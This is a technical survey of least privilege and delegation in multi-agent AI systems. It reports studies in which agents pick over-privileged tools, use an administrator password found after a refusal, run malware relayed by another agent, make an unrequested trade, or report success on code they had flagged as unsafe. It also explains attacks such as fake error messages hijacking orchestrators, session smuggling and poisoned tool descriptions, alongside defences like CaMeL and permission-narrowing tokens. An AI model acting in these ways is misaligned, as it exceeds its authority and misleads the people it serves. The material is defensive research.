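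In the test with 1,708 decisions, the models also chose an option in 22.1% of cases even though another was at least as safe on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Nearly all of these choices counted as minimal, so a model can score almost perfectly for restraint and still hold more power than it needed.

### Training agents to prefer weaker tools

Ordinary safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, doesn't reliably stop them from choosing tools with more privileges than the task needs. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. For a version of Qwen2.5, the score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For a version of Ministral, the rate of over-privileged choices fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. A request to enroll a student is harmless, so training a model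 to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to avoid an over-privileged tool for that task.

They then trained three small Qwen models specifically to prefer weaker tools. The models first learned from worked examples that compared the tools' permissions and retried after errors. In a second stage, they practised on new tasks and received a reward for each attempt. Leaving out small adjustments for length and efficiency, the rewards were:

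| What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completed the task with weaker tools only | 1 |
| Tried every weaker tool before using a stronger one | 0.3 |
| Used a stronger tool before trying every weaker one | −1 |
| Anything else | 0.1 |

Training reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the variant of Qwen3-4B that reasons before acting ended at 18.9%. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use fell by at most about 4%. The training scenarios were new but followed the benchmark's design, including weaker tools that fail once and then work, so an agent could learn this pattern without learning much about privilege.

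In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,500 tasks in which commands actually ran in a sandbox. On new tasks of the same kind, the share of runs in which the model completed the task but used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Its rate on ToolPrivBench barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%.

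After training on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench's situations, the rate fell to 38.1%, and to 26.7% with an added instruction to respect least privilege. So training can help, but this model needed training on situations like those in the test. The published results come from the best of three training runs, which completed 97.6% of a smaller set of tasks safely, compared with about 86% for the other two.

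### Showing the model how powerful each tool is

A simpler approach is to tell the model how much privilege each tool has. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) describes an October experiment with all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios and eight models. The researchers added a short label to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 8/10". In other conditions, they instructed the model to follow least privilege and retry before switching to a stronger tool, or combined this instruction with the labels. As a control, they used labels in the same format that gave a typical response time, which is unrelated to privilege.

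The table leaves out Llama-3.1-8B, which often called tools that did not exist. "Too early" means the agent used a stronger tool while a weaker one was untried, and "safely done" means it completed the task with weaker tools only. All figures are percentages of scenarios.

| Model | Too early: no help | Too early: labels | Too early: both | Safely done: no help | Safely done: labels | Safely done: both |
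|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

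Labels alone reduced early use of stronger tools in every model that had much room to improve. The response-time labels didn't reduce it in any model, so the effect depended on the labels' content. But most models still completed hardly any more tasks safely, because they tried the three weaker tools first and then used a stronger one.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3.5-397B to publish an article. Without help, the model tried one weaker tool, received an error and switched to a stronger one. With labels, it tried each of the three weaker tools once, received an error each time and switched to the same stronger tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, and the call succeeded.

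The benchmark doesn't count the second of these runs as over-privileged, because the agent had tried every weaker tool, even though any of them would have worked on a second call. The benchmark's rate can therefore make an agent look much more restrained than it is. Without help, Kimi K2.5 used a stronger tool too early in 18.0% of scenarios but used one at some point in 87.3%. With labels, DeepSeek-v3.2's benchmark rate improved, but its overall use of stronger tools rose from 62.9% of scenarios to 71.3%.

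The instruction alone increased safe completions more than labels alone did, probably because it told the models to retry. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it also worked better than the two combined, with 68.9% and 30.0% of tasks completed safely, respectively. Claude's figures were low because it usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which left the task undone but gave the user a chance to decide what to do.

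Parkinson and colleagues still call for enforcement outside the model, because nothing forces a model to act on a label. Even under each model's best condition, five of the eight completed fewer than a third of the tasks without a stronger tool. Labels can also be wrong. When the researchers replaced 30% of the numeric labels with random numbers in a smaller test, most of the benefit remained, which also means a model may follow a false label. An attacker who can edit a tool's description could make a powerful tool look harmless. The study's correct labels also separated weaker from stronger tools perfectly in every scenario, which real labels are unlikely to do.

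### When the stronger tool costs nothing

In ToolPrivBench, a stronger tool works on the first call and breaks nothing, while each weaker tool fails once. An agent that switches to the stronger tool is arguably responding sensibly to an artificial situation. Yang and colleagues simulated the tools to avoid real damage and to ensure that the weaker ones were sufficient, but they acknowledge that this set-up leaves out much of the complexity of real systems.

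The objection is a good reason not to read the results as everyday error rates. Before its training, the model used by Tu and Tu made over-privileged choices in 45.2% of ToolPrivBench scenarios, but completed a task with excess authority in only 4.56% of runs in their own environment. The two figures measure different things, and the model had instructions about least privilege in only one of the tests. Even so, the gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on how often a test offers a stronger tool just after a weaker one has failed. Parkinson and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models without tool failures, and these models used a stronger tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of runs.

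But real tools do fail, and agents have switched to stronger access in systems where their commands had real effects. In the database experiment by Kaya and colleagues, when a command was refused, some agents used an administrator's password they had come across.

With real tools too, an agent often loses nothing by choosing the stronger one. When Railway's system accepted the request to delete PocketOS's volume, PocketOS and its customers bore the loss. Earlier schemes for employees deducted riskier access from a budget and expected people to use it sparingly because heavy use could bring an audit. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa point out that an agent doesn't fear an audit. They propose a system that gives an agent a small set of permissions and counts any temporary additions against a limit that the agent can't override. They have not yet tested how well this works.

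A correct call through a stronger tool may also do no damage at all. The shop example shows how the choice of tool and the chance of an error combine. Suppose the assistant has one tool that can change a single order and another that uses the owner login. It picks the owner tool for 2.6% of address changes, which was Claude 4.6 Sonnet's rate in the original benchmark, and 1% of its calls are wrong with either tool. As before, a wrong call damages one row through the narrow tool and 100,000 through the owner login. The expected damage per call is

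0.026 × 0.01 × 100,000 + 0.974 × 0.01 × 1 ≈ 26 rows.

Removing the unnecessary owner tool would reduce the expected damage about 2,600-fold, to 0.01 rows, even with one of the most restrained models in the benchmark.

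## How one agent's output steers another

Taking the owner tool away from the shop's assistant protects the orders table only if no other agent will use such a tool for it. If the shop also runs a maintenance agent with the owner login, and the assistant can message that agent, a mistaken or planted request can still affect every order. The damage a group of agents can do therefore depends on which agent acts next and what instructions it receives.

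### Content and status reports

An orchestrator usually picks the next agent by having its model read the plan, the earlier steps and the latest reply. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, distinguish two kinds of information in these messages. Data is the content itself, such as the text of a customer's letter. Metadata, such as status reports and error messages, describes how the work is going. If the shop's file reader returns a letter, the orchestrator can summarise it. If the file reader reports that the letter is damaged and needs repair, the orchestrator looks for an agent that repairs files.

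An orchestrator has to act on error reports to get past problems such as a locked file. Developers can tell the model never to follow instructions in a customer's letter, but letters and error reports both reach it as text, so a letter worded like an error message can pass for a real error report.

An agent can send a false report even when no one has attacked it. In the database benchmark described earlier, most failed runs ended with a normal-looking message. An orchestrator that received such a message from the shop's assistant would have no sign that the address was wrong, so it would likely go on to the packing note.

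Triedman and colleagues tested three ways of deciding who acts next:

- In a fixed order, called round robin, each agent takes its turn in a sequence set at the start.
- With a central orchestrator, one agent knows all the others and chooses among them at every step.
- An orchestrator with a task ledger also keeps a separate record of the task, which it consults to check that the work is on course.

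In all three, each agent sees part of the history of what the others have done.

### A file that looks like an error message

In the basic case, a user asks the system to show the contents of a file that came from an attacker. The file reader correctly returns the text, but the text imitates an error message saying that the file can't be read and has to be run as a program. The orchestrator takes this for the file reader's report and hands the file to the agent that can run code, which then runs the attacker's program.

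Triedman and colleagues write the sequence of steps as an action trace. *A*ᵢ^α means that agent *A*ᵢ takes action α, with the document in brackets if there is one, and each arrow carries the output of one action to the agent that acts next. With *A*₁ as the orchestrator, *A*₂ as the file reader and *A*₃ as the code runner, the trace for a harmless file *d* is

*A*₁^ask → *A*₂^read(*d*) → *A*₁^answer.

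For the attacker's file *d*′ it becomes

*A*₁^ask → *A*₂^read(*d*′) → *A*₁^delegate → *A*₃^run(*d*′).

The traces are identical until the file reader's output comes back. Triedman and colleagues define control-flow hijacking as an input that replaces the rest of the trace with actions the attacker chose. They call it a confused deputy problem because the orchestrator trusts the file reader and so accepts the attacker's request as the file reader's report.

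The researchers tested the attack in AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building groups of agents. In the main test, the user asked about a web page that led the system to download a malicious file. The researchers paired each of three styles of false error with each of two wordings of the user's request and ran each pairing ten times, for a total of 60 runs for most combinations of framework and model. They counted an attack as successful when the system was about to run the attacker's code.

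| Framework and arrangement | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Average as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, task ledger | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 58% |
| AutoGen, central orchestrator | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 64% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 58% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested | 53% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 45% |

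The published averages range from 45% to 64%, but the three for AutoGen don't match the results in their rows. Those results average 67%, 70% and 77%, which are the averages the paper gives for a malicious file already on the user's computer. The results for local files average 58%, 64% and 58%. The paper seems to have swapped the two sets of averages, so its headline range understates how often the web page worked.

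Running agents in a fixed order does little to protect a system if outside text can still determine what each agent does. The fixed order was the most vulnerable of AutoGen's three arrangements, probably because the code runner always gets a turn and can read the false error in the shared history.

For comparison, the researchers tried three older prompt-injection texts, which almost never worked, and they concluded that hijacking is a new kind of attack. It is still prompt injection under a broad definition, but the comparison shows that a system can resist familiar injection texts and still act on a believable error message.

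### When one agent refuses

GPT-4o never ran the attacker's code when the user asked for it directly, and it refused outright in 72% of those runs. But in the web-page test, systems built on the same model ran the code 58% to 90% of the time. The two Gemini models never refused a direct request, so the attack had much less resistance to bypass in their case.

Sometimes an agent did recognise the danger and the system ran the code anyway. Triedman and colleagues describe several such runs:

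- In CrewAI, an agent decided that running the file could be unsafe and practised on a harmless dummy file instead. Since the dummy wasn't what the user had asked for, the system went back to the original file and ran it.
- In AutoGen, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The agent for reading files then wrote some itself, with a comment warning that nobody should run it, and the code runner ran it.
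- In other CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

In one AutoGen run, the user asked for a description of a harmless file with no planted text. After describing it, the system looked around the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

The cases in the paper show how a system can carry on after one of its agents refuses, though the paper doesn't count how often this happened. An orchestrator may treat a refusal like any other failed step and look for another way to finish the task. Trying another way is useful when a website is down. To make a refusal final, the harness would have to block the action for every agent, not just the one that refused.

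### Commands from another agent

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that rejects a command from other sources will run it for another agent. They gave 18 models the same disguised malware in three ways. In the first, the attacker typed the command to an agent with a terminal. In the second, the agent found the command hidden in a document while answering an honest user's question. In the third, one agent read the document, and a second agent, built on the same model, had the terminal and carried out the first agent's requests.

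| Source of the command | Models that ran the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| The attacker, directly | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| A document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the document, and Llama 4 resisted both the document and the direct request, but all three ran the malware when the request came from another agent. In the direct test, five models identified the command as malicious in their reasoning and still ran it.

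These percentages are the share of models that were vulnerable, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The researchers tried six wordings, up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. The 100% result is stronger than that criterion suggests, because one wording worked on every model in the two-agent test.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents, but their experiment doesn't quite isolate trust. The first agent passed on only the command, without the urgent and suspicious language around it in the document, and the second agent's whole job was to carry out such requests. The second agent may have complied because the message looked less suspicious, and it might have done the same if a person had sent the same words.

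In a smaller test with three of the models, the agents had only a tool for checking network connections. The direct and document attacks still worked because the model included the attacker's extra command in the tool's input, which the tool passed to a shell. The two-agent attack failed because the second agent took only the network address from the message. That attack worked again when the tool was a file-search program that can also start other programs. The capabilities of the second agent's tool therefore affected the result even when the agent was willing to help.

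### Descriptions that win a place in the plan

An agent chooses its tools from their descriptions, so a tool's maker can influence the agent's plan before the agent calls the tool. In *Les Dissonances*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues studied malicious tools described as preparing another tool's input, checking its output or handling its errors.

For example, a financial news tool needs a company's stock symbol, and a second tool provides symbol lookup. Agents called the lookup tool first, even when the model already knew the symbol. The lookup tool can then copy private details from the request or return a false symbol that the news tool uses. No agent has disobeyed the user, and the extra step looks sensible in the log.

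Li and colleagues built a program that generates and tests such helpers. They ran it against 66 real tools from LangChain and a similar library, Llama-Index. For 75% of the tools, a malicious helper got into the agent's plan. For 72% of those tools, the helper could collect data from other steps, and for 68% it could falsify results. The attack assumes that a developer has already made the malicious helper available to the agent. The researchers consider this realistic because developers often import tools in bundles, and some tools load their descriptions from a remote server, where the maker can change them later.

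They also rewrote tool descriptions to appeal to models, for instance by stressing efficiency. In most cases, agents choosing between two similar tools picked the rewritten one more than half the time. The models tested, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, are old. Llama 3.1 also tended to pick whichever tool came first, so some of its scores near 50% mean little.

Agents can advertise themselves in the same way, through the cards they publish under Agent2Agent. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) shows that instructions hidden in a card can affect how the calling agent delegates work if that agent puts the card straight into its model's context.

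### ServiceNow: a weak agent finds a stronger one

Now Assist, an AI platform from the business-software company ServiceNow, lets agents find and call each other even if no developer has linked them in a workflow. AppOmni, which sells security products for business software, demonstrated how an attacker could exploit this. The Hacker News reported the finding in November 2025.

Three default settings let the agents reach each other. The available models supported discovery, agents published to the same chat channel joined one team, and each published agent was visible to the rest. In the demonstration, Aaron Costello of AppOmni set up two of the platform's ready-made agents for an administrator. One reads and categorises support tickets, and the other can also create and change records.

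1. A user who was only allowed to create tickets put hidden instructions in a ticket's description.
2. The administrator asked the categorising agent to process that ticket.
3. The instructions called for text from a confidential ticket, which the categorising agent could not copy by itself. The platform found the record-management agent and gave it the job.
4. That agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read it.

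By default, the agents ran with the rights of the person who had started the conversation, in this case the administrator. The platform's access rules would have stopped the attacker from opening the confidential ticket, but they allowed the administrator's agents to open it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and to email records out of the system.

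ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello agreed, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" rather than a bug in the AI. The attack also works only if the powerful tools run without a person's approval. Customers can change that setting if they know about it, but Costello found that users often didn't realise their agents had joined a team. He recommends requiring approval for tools that change records or send email, and splitting agents into separate teams so that one that reads outside text can't call one with much greater powers.

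AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it gains if customers are worried. ServiceNow's confirmation makes the account of the mechanism credible, but the demonstration doesn't show how many customers had this combination of settings or whether anyone had exploited it.

### Agent2Agent: the helper asks for something back

In the ServiceNow case, the attacker controlled a ticket but neither of the agents. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a technique called agent session smuggling, in which the attacker runs one of the agents. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) reported on the technique in early November.

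Agent2Agent lets two agents hold a multi-turn conversation, so the called agent can ask for missing details. In the demonstrations, a user's financial assistant asked a remote research assistant for news about the AI market. Before answering, the research assistant sent what looked like follow-up questions, and in replying to them the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation.

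In the second demonstration, the research assistant added requests of its own before it delivered the news. The financial assistant used its trading tool to buy ten shares the user had not ordered. The researchers could see each exchange because they used a developer's interface. In an ordinary chat window, the user would probably have seen only the news summary.

Unit 42 found no flaw in the protocol itself and had not seen the attack in real use. The weakness would exist in any system where an agent trusts the other side of a continuing conversation. Unit 42 recommends, among other measures, that agents present cryptographically signed cards, which would expose an impostor but not an agent whose owner is malicious. The trade would have failed if the harness had asked the user to confirm it in a separate window that the model can't write to. Such a window would not have helped with the first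 demonstration unless the harness also checked the assistant's replies.

### Newer models, with and without attackers

Triedman and colleagues used models from 2024, and Lupinacci and colleagues used models from mid-2025 or earlier. In tests from the second half of 2026, some newer models resisted particular attacks, while others still acted on whatever they received from another agent or a website.

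In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) gave a single agent and a team of agents the same web tasks, tools and models. In one attack, a website gets a shopping agent to hand part of its task to a research agent. A second website then gets the research agent to hand a task back. The framework, CrewAI, requires each delegation to finish before the next one starts, so the circular delegation crashes the run. The attack worked 80% of the time on average with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it, and detected the attack in 92% of runs.

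A single agent can't fall for this attack, since it has no other agent to delegate to. The study's other two attacks, which targeted saved passwords and login sessions, could hit both single agents and teams. Their success depended mostly on the model, though for each attack at least one combination of model and settings was much more vulnerable as a team. Malla and Siby attribute this partly to lost context. In the session attack, one agent downloads a file with login tokens and returns control to the agent that called it. When it is later asked to upload the file, it no longer has the information that the file is sensitive. Warnings in the prompt reduced attackers' success rate against one model from 100% to 8%, but barely helped the others.

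In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that agents can mislead each other without any attack. Each agent managed one person's calendar, and together they had to schedule meetings between a professor and up to seven students or teaching assistants. In one configuration every agent used GPT-5.4, and in the other the professor's agent usually used Claude Opus 4.8.

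When the professor's agent kept a separate context for each conversation, the mixed group failed every group meeting with three or more assistants. The agent couldn't combine one assistant's reply with another's, and sometimes different assistants booked different times for the same meeting. With one shared context, the group succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs. But the shared context caused other errors in the individual meetings. In some runs a student's agent changed an existing appointment because it mistook that appointment for the one with the professor.

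The agents also treated each other's claims as facts. When one agent falsely reported that somebody's other appointment had been cancelled, the receiving agent changed the calendar in every run where both agents used GPT-5.4, and in 20% to 30% of runs with the mixed pair. Some agents acted even after noting that nobody had verified the cancellation. The researchers had refined the false claims on GPT-5.4 only, so the lower rate may understate how susceptible Opus is. An honest agent that misread a calendar could send the same message, and the receiving agent would have no better way to check it.

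### Fixing the plan before reading the text

If outside text can redirect a system because the orchestrator plans while reading, one remedy is to plan before reading. CaMeL, an existing defence for single agents, uses two models. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program that lists the tool calls to make. The second model processes outside text, for example by summarising it, but cannot call tools. The text can affect the program's values and which of its existing branches runs, but it can't add a call.

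Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that a group of agents can still be attacked when every agent is protected this way. They asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained a planted instruction. The orchestrator's program put the summary into its message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated that message as the user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to an outsider, without any of the three agents departing from its plan.

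The researchers prove that this problem is inherent in such groups, assuming the agents are flexible enough to chain calls. Suppose an agent has a tool that returns untrusted text. If the agent can call another agent, some request will make it use the tool and put the result into an instruction to that other agent. If it can't, another agent calls it, and that caller can receive the text and put it into the next instruction it sends. In both cases, a planning model receives outside text as a request. The proof shows that some requests are unsafe, not that all are.

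Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a sealed value. In the shop, the orchestrator might normally send the assistant "Write a packing note with this text", followed by the customer's words. Under multi-CaMeL, the instruction contains only the first part, and the customer's words travel separately as the sealed value. The assistant's program can pass this value to `write_file`, but the assistant's planning model never receives it. The software that runs the program tracks which values came from tools and rejects any instruction that depends on one.

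They tested this with 949 attacks per model, adapted from an established benchmark for single agents. The figures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
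| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from protecting each agent separately, and nearly all of it occurs in two older models. Every attack that still succeeded had crossed from one agent to another as part of an instruction. The two newest models did well without any defence, but the researchers warn that the absence of successful attacks on GPT-5.5 does not mean it is immune, because in a large test, attackers who adapted to a model had some success against every leading model. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark.

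Protecting each agent separately can be enough when the attack has to change one agent's own plan. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) describes an orchestrator whose database agent can read private data only if the person asking is authorized to see it. An unauthorized attacker can plant text in public records and wait for an authorized person to ask. When Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent in this set-up its own CaMeL protection, the attack failed in all five trials because the planted text could not add a query for private data to the database agent's plan.

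A plan made in advance is less useful when the right next step depends on what a document contains. If a customer's letter asks for both an address change and a refund, the program can handle the refund only if the plan already includes a step for it. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, protecting each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the total loss was about 14 points.

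Outside text can still affect which of a plan's steps run. If the shop's program sends every letter classed as a refund request to the accounts agent, a customer can reach that agent by writing a letter that looks like a refund request. CaMeL can enforce extra rules on which data may go into which call, but the researchers tested it without them. A fixed plan also doesn't change the agents' permissions, so a planned address change with the wrong order number would still go through.

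## Passing permissions from agent to agent

When an orchestrator gives a sub-agent part of a task, it usually passes on access as well. Much current software passes on all of the orchestrator's permissions. If the sub-agent's access is broad, a misread message or a planted instruction further down the chain can do as much damage as it could at the top.

### From the manager's request to the payment service

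Suppose the shop's manager asks the orchestrator to summarise the week's complaints. The orchestrator can also issue refunds, because the manager sometimes asks for them. It gives the summarising job to a sub-agent, which calls a tool that reads the complaints. In the simplest set-up, all the shop's agents and tools share one service credential.

| Step | Credential | What the receiver can know |
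|---|---|---|
| Manager to orchestrator | The manager's login | Who she is and exactly what she asked |
| Orchestrator to sub-agent | The shop's service credential | The orchestrator's wording of the task |
| Sub-agent to tool | The same service credential | The arguments of the call |
| Tool to database or payment service | The same service credential | That a valid credential came with the request |

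By the last step, nothing identifies the manager or her request. If one complaint contains a planted demand for a refund and the sub-agent follows it, the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which a user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, and one message asks for a payment. The orchestrator passes the payment request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out that the user had authorised only reading.

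Each agent takes its instructions from one party and its authority from another, as did the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing records. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, concludes that every agent acting for a chain of others is a potential confused deputy. Sharing a credential between agents increases the risk, because the agent that reads strangers' letters can then do everything the refund agent can.

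An agent can instead reuse the user's own token, which *AI Identity* (2026) calls impersonation. The tool can then identify the user's account, but it can't distinguish the manager from an agent acting for her, and the agent can do whatever she can.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested what sub-agents inherit in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, using three permission modes in each. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, also lets sub-agents inherit their parent's tools by default.

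### The subset rule

The remedy is attenuation: each time an agent passes permissions on, the receiver gets at most what the giver has. If *P*ₚ is the parent's set of permissions and *P*_c the child's, then *P*_c ⊆ *P*ₚ. Tallam defines the effective permissions of a whole chain as the intersection of its members' sets, leaving out any that have expired:

*P*_eff = *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

For the shop, the sets might be:

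- Manager: {read complaints, read orders, change addresses, issue refunds}
- Orchestrator: {read complaints, read orders, issue refunds, email customers}
- Summarising sub-agent: {read complaints, read stock levels}

The manager and the orchestrator share three permissions: read complaints, read orders and issue refunds. A sub-agent that inherited its parent's permissions could therefore issue refunds. Under the intersection rule, the sub-agent can only read complaints while working on this request. It can't read stock levels, because the manager isn't allowed to see them. If it follows a planted instruction to issue a refund, the call fails.

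The rule also has to cover time and amounts. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires that a child's permission end no later than its parent's and that its budget fit within what the parent has left. Suppose the orchestrator may refund up to €200 in total and lets two sub-agents refund up to €150 each. Each allowance is below the limit, but together they come to €300, so the software has to check the sum.

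Strict intersection can stop a specialist from doing its job. If an orchestrator with no refund rights sends a justified claim to a refund agent, the refund agent can't issue the refund, because the intersection of their permissions doesn't include that right. Giving the orchestrator the right just so it can pass it on would make the orchestrator more dangerous. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* instead requires a new grant from an independent authority, and the refund agent acts on that grant rather than on the orchestrator's word.

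### Tokens that can only get weaker

A rule about subsets needs software to enforce it. One method is a macaroon, a token to which any holder can add restrictions but from which no holder can remove them. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes its construction as a chain of HMACs. An HMAC is a short code computed from a message and a secret key, and nobody without the key can produce the right code. In the shop, it could work like this:

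1. The authorisation server holds a secret key *K*. It gives the orchestrator a token that names the manager's session, with the code *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, session).
2. The orchestrator adds the restriction "only read complaints" and computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, restriction). It passes on the session name, the restriction and *s*₁, but keeps *s*₀.
3. The sub-agent presents the token with its call. The tool's server, which also knows *K*, recomputes both codes and checks that the call obeys the restriction.

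To remove the restriction, the sub-agent would need *s*₀, which it can't work out from *s*₁. It can add another restriction, such as "only until 10:15", by computing a further code from *s*₁.

Restrictions can also catch accidental errors. If the shop's software adds "only order 4417" before any agent receives the token, a call for order 4471 will fail.

A macaroon doesn't force the orchestrator to add a restriction, so a careless or hijacked orchestrator can pass on its full token. In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), software outside the agents therefore computes the narrower permissions at each step. Macaroons also require the server that checks them to know the secret key or ask a server that does. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures, which a server can check without a shared secret. *AIP* (2026) calls Biscuit the existing format closest to a solution, but notes that separate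 systems using it have no common way to interpret each other's tokens.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, issue a separate signed token for each action on each resource. In their banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A child token has to satisfy

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

where *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls, *e* the expiry time and *d* how many more times agents may pass it on. The marked letters belong to the child. The shop's orchestrator could pass on its token for reading complaints and keep its refund token. Before each call by a sub-agent, a gateway checks every link of the chain back to the original token.

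### What token exchange records

Many companies already use OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account. Its token exchange extension lets an agent present the user's token to an authorisation server and receive a new one that names both of them. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) explains that each further agent adds one more level to the record. The summarising sub-agent's token might contain:

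```json
{
  "sub": "manager",
  "scope": "complaints:read refunds:issue",
  "act": {
    "sub": "summarising-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The token now shows the tool that the summarising agent is acting for the manager through the orchestrator, but it still allows refunds. An agent can ask for a narrower token, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends this for centrally managed systems. But Muruaga points out that recording the chain of delegation doesn't narrow the permissions, and that token exchange doesn't automatically reduce them at each step. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a related standard, would require each step's permissions to be a subset of the previous holder's and the receiving service to verify this.

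### What existing systems lack

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, compared existing systems against eight requirements. They wanted every permission to be traceable to a person and to narrow at each step of delegation. Credentials should be short-lived and unusable if stolen, and their keys should change automatically. Revocation should spread promptly, a tamper-evident log should record each privileged action, and software outside the model should make the permission decisions.

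By default, the agent frameworks CrewAI, AutoGen and LangGraph met none of the eight requirements. MCP's authorisation rules provided short-lived tokens and partly met several other requirements, but both of the paper's tables show that they did not narrow permissions from agent to agent. The tables differ on how far MCP covers key changes, revocation and logging. None of nine existing standards and specifications covered all the requirements. Macaroons and Biscuit, for example, cover narrowing but not automatic key changes.

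Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, but for CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code, and for MCP they read the specification. They work for a company that sells a product for controlling agents' access. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen don't present themselves as authorisation systems. Developers can add the missing checks, but only if they know the checks are missing.

### Two permitted actions, one harmful result

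Even a correctly narrowed set of permissions can include two that are dangerous together. Suppose a sub-agent may read complaints, which include customers' addresses, and may email couriers about lost parcels. There is a good reason for each permission, but together they let the sub-agent send all those addresses to an outsider.

Muruaga adds a list of forbidden combinations to the permissions. A scope *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*) contains the allowed resources, actions and classes of data, plus the pairs of actions *X* that may not both occur in a session. Two scopes combine as

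*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

As agents pass work down a chain, their permissions shrink and prohibitions accumulate. A gateway records which kinds of action have already happened, so it can block an external email after an agent has read confidential data. Muruaga proves that this prevents every forbidden outcome that needs a pair of actions, as long as the gateway checks calls one at a time and its list of forbidden pairs includes a necessary pair for each outcome.

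The first condition is hard to meet. In 544 test cases of data theft, the complete list blocked every attack, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was removed. An attacker can also add an intermediate step, such as copying the data to a file and then sending the file to a colleague. The gateway catches this only if it has a rule for the longer sequence. The gateway also discards its history at the end of each session, so an attack spread over two sessions gets through.

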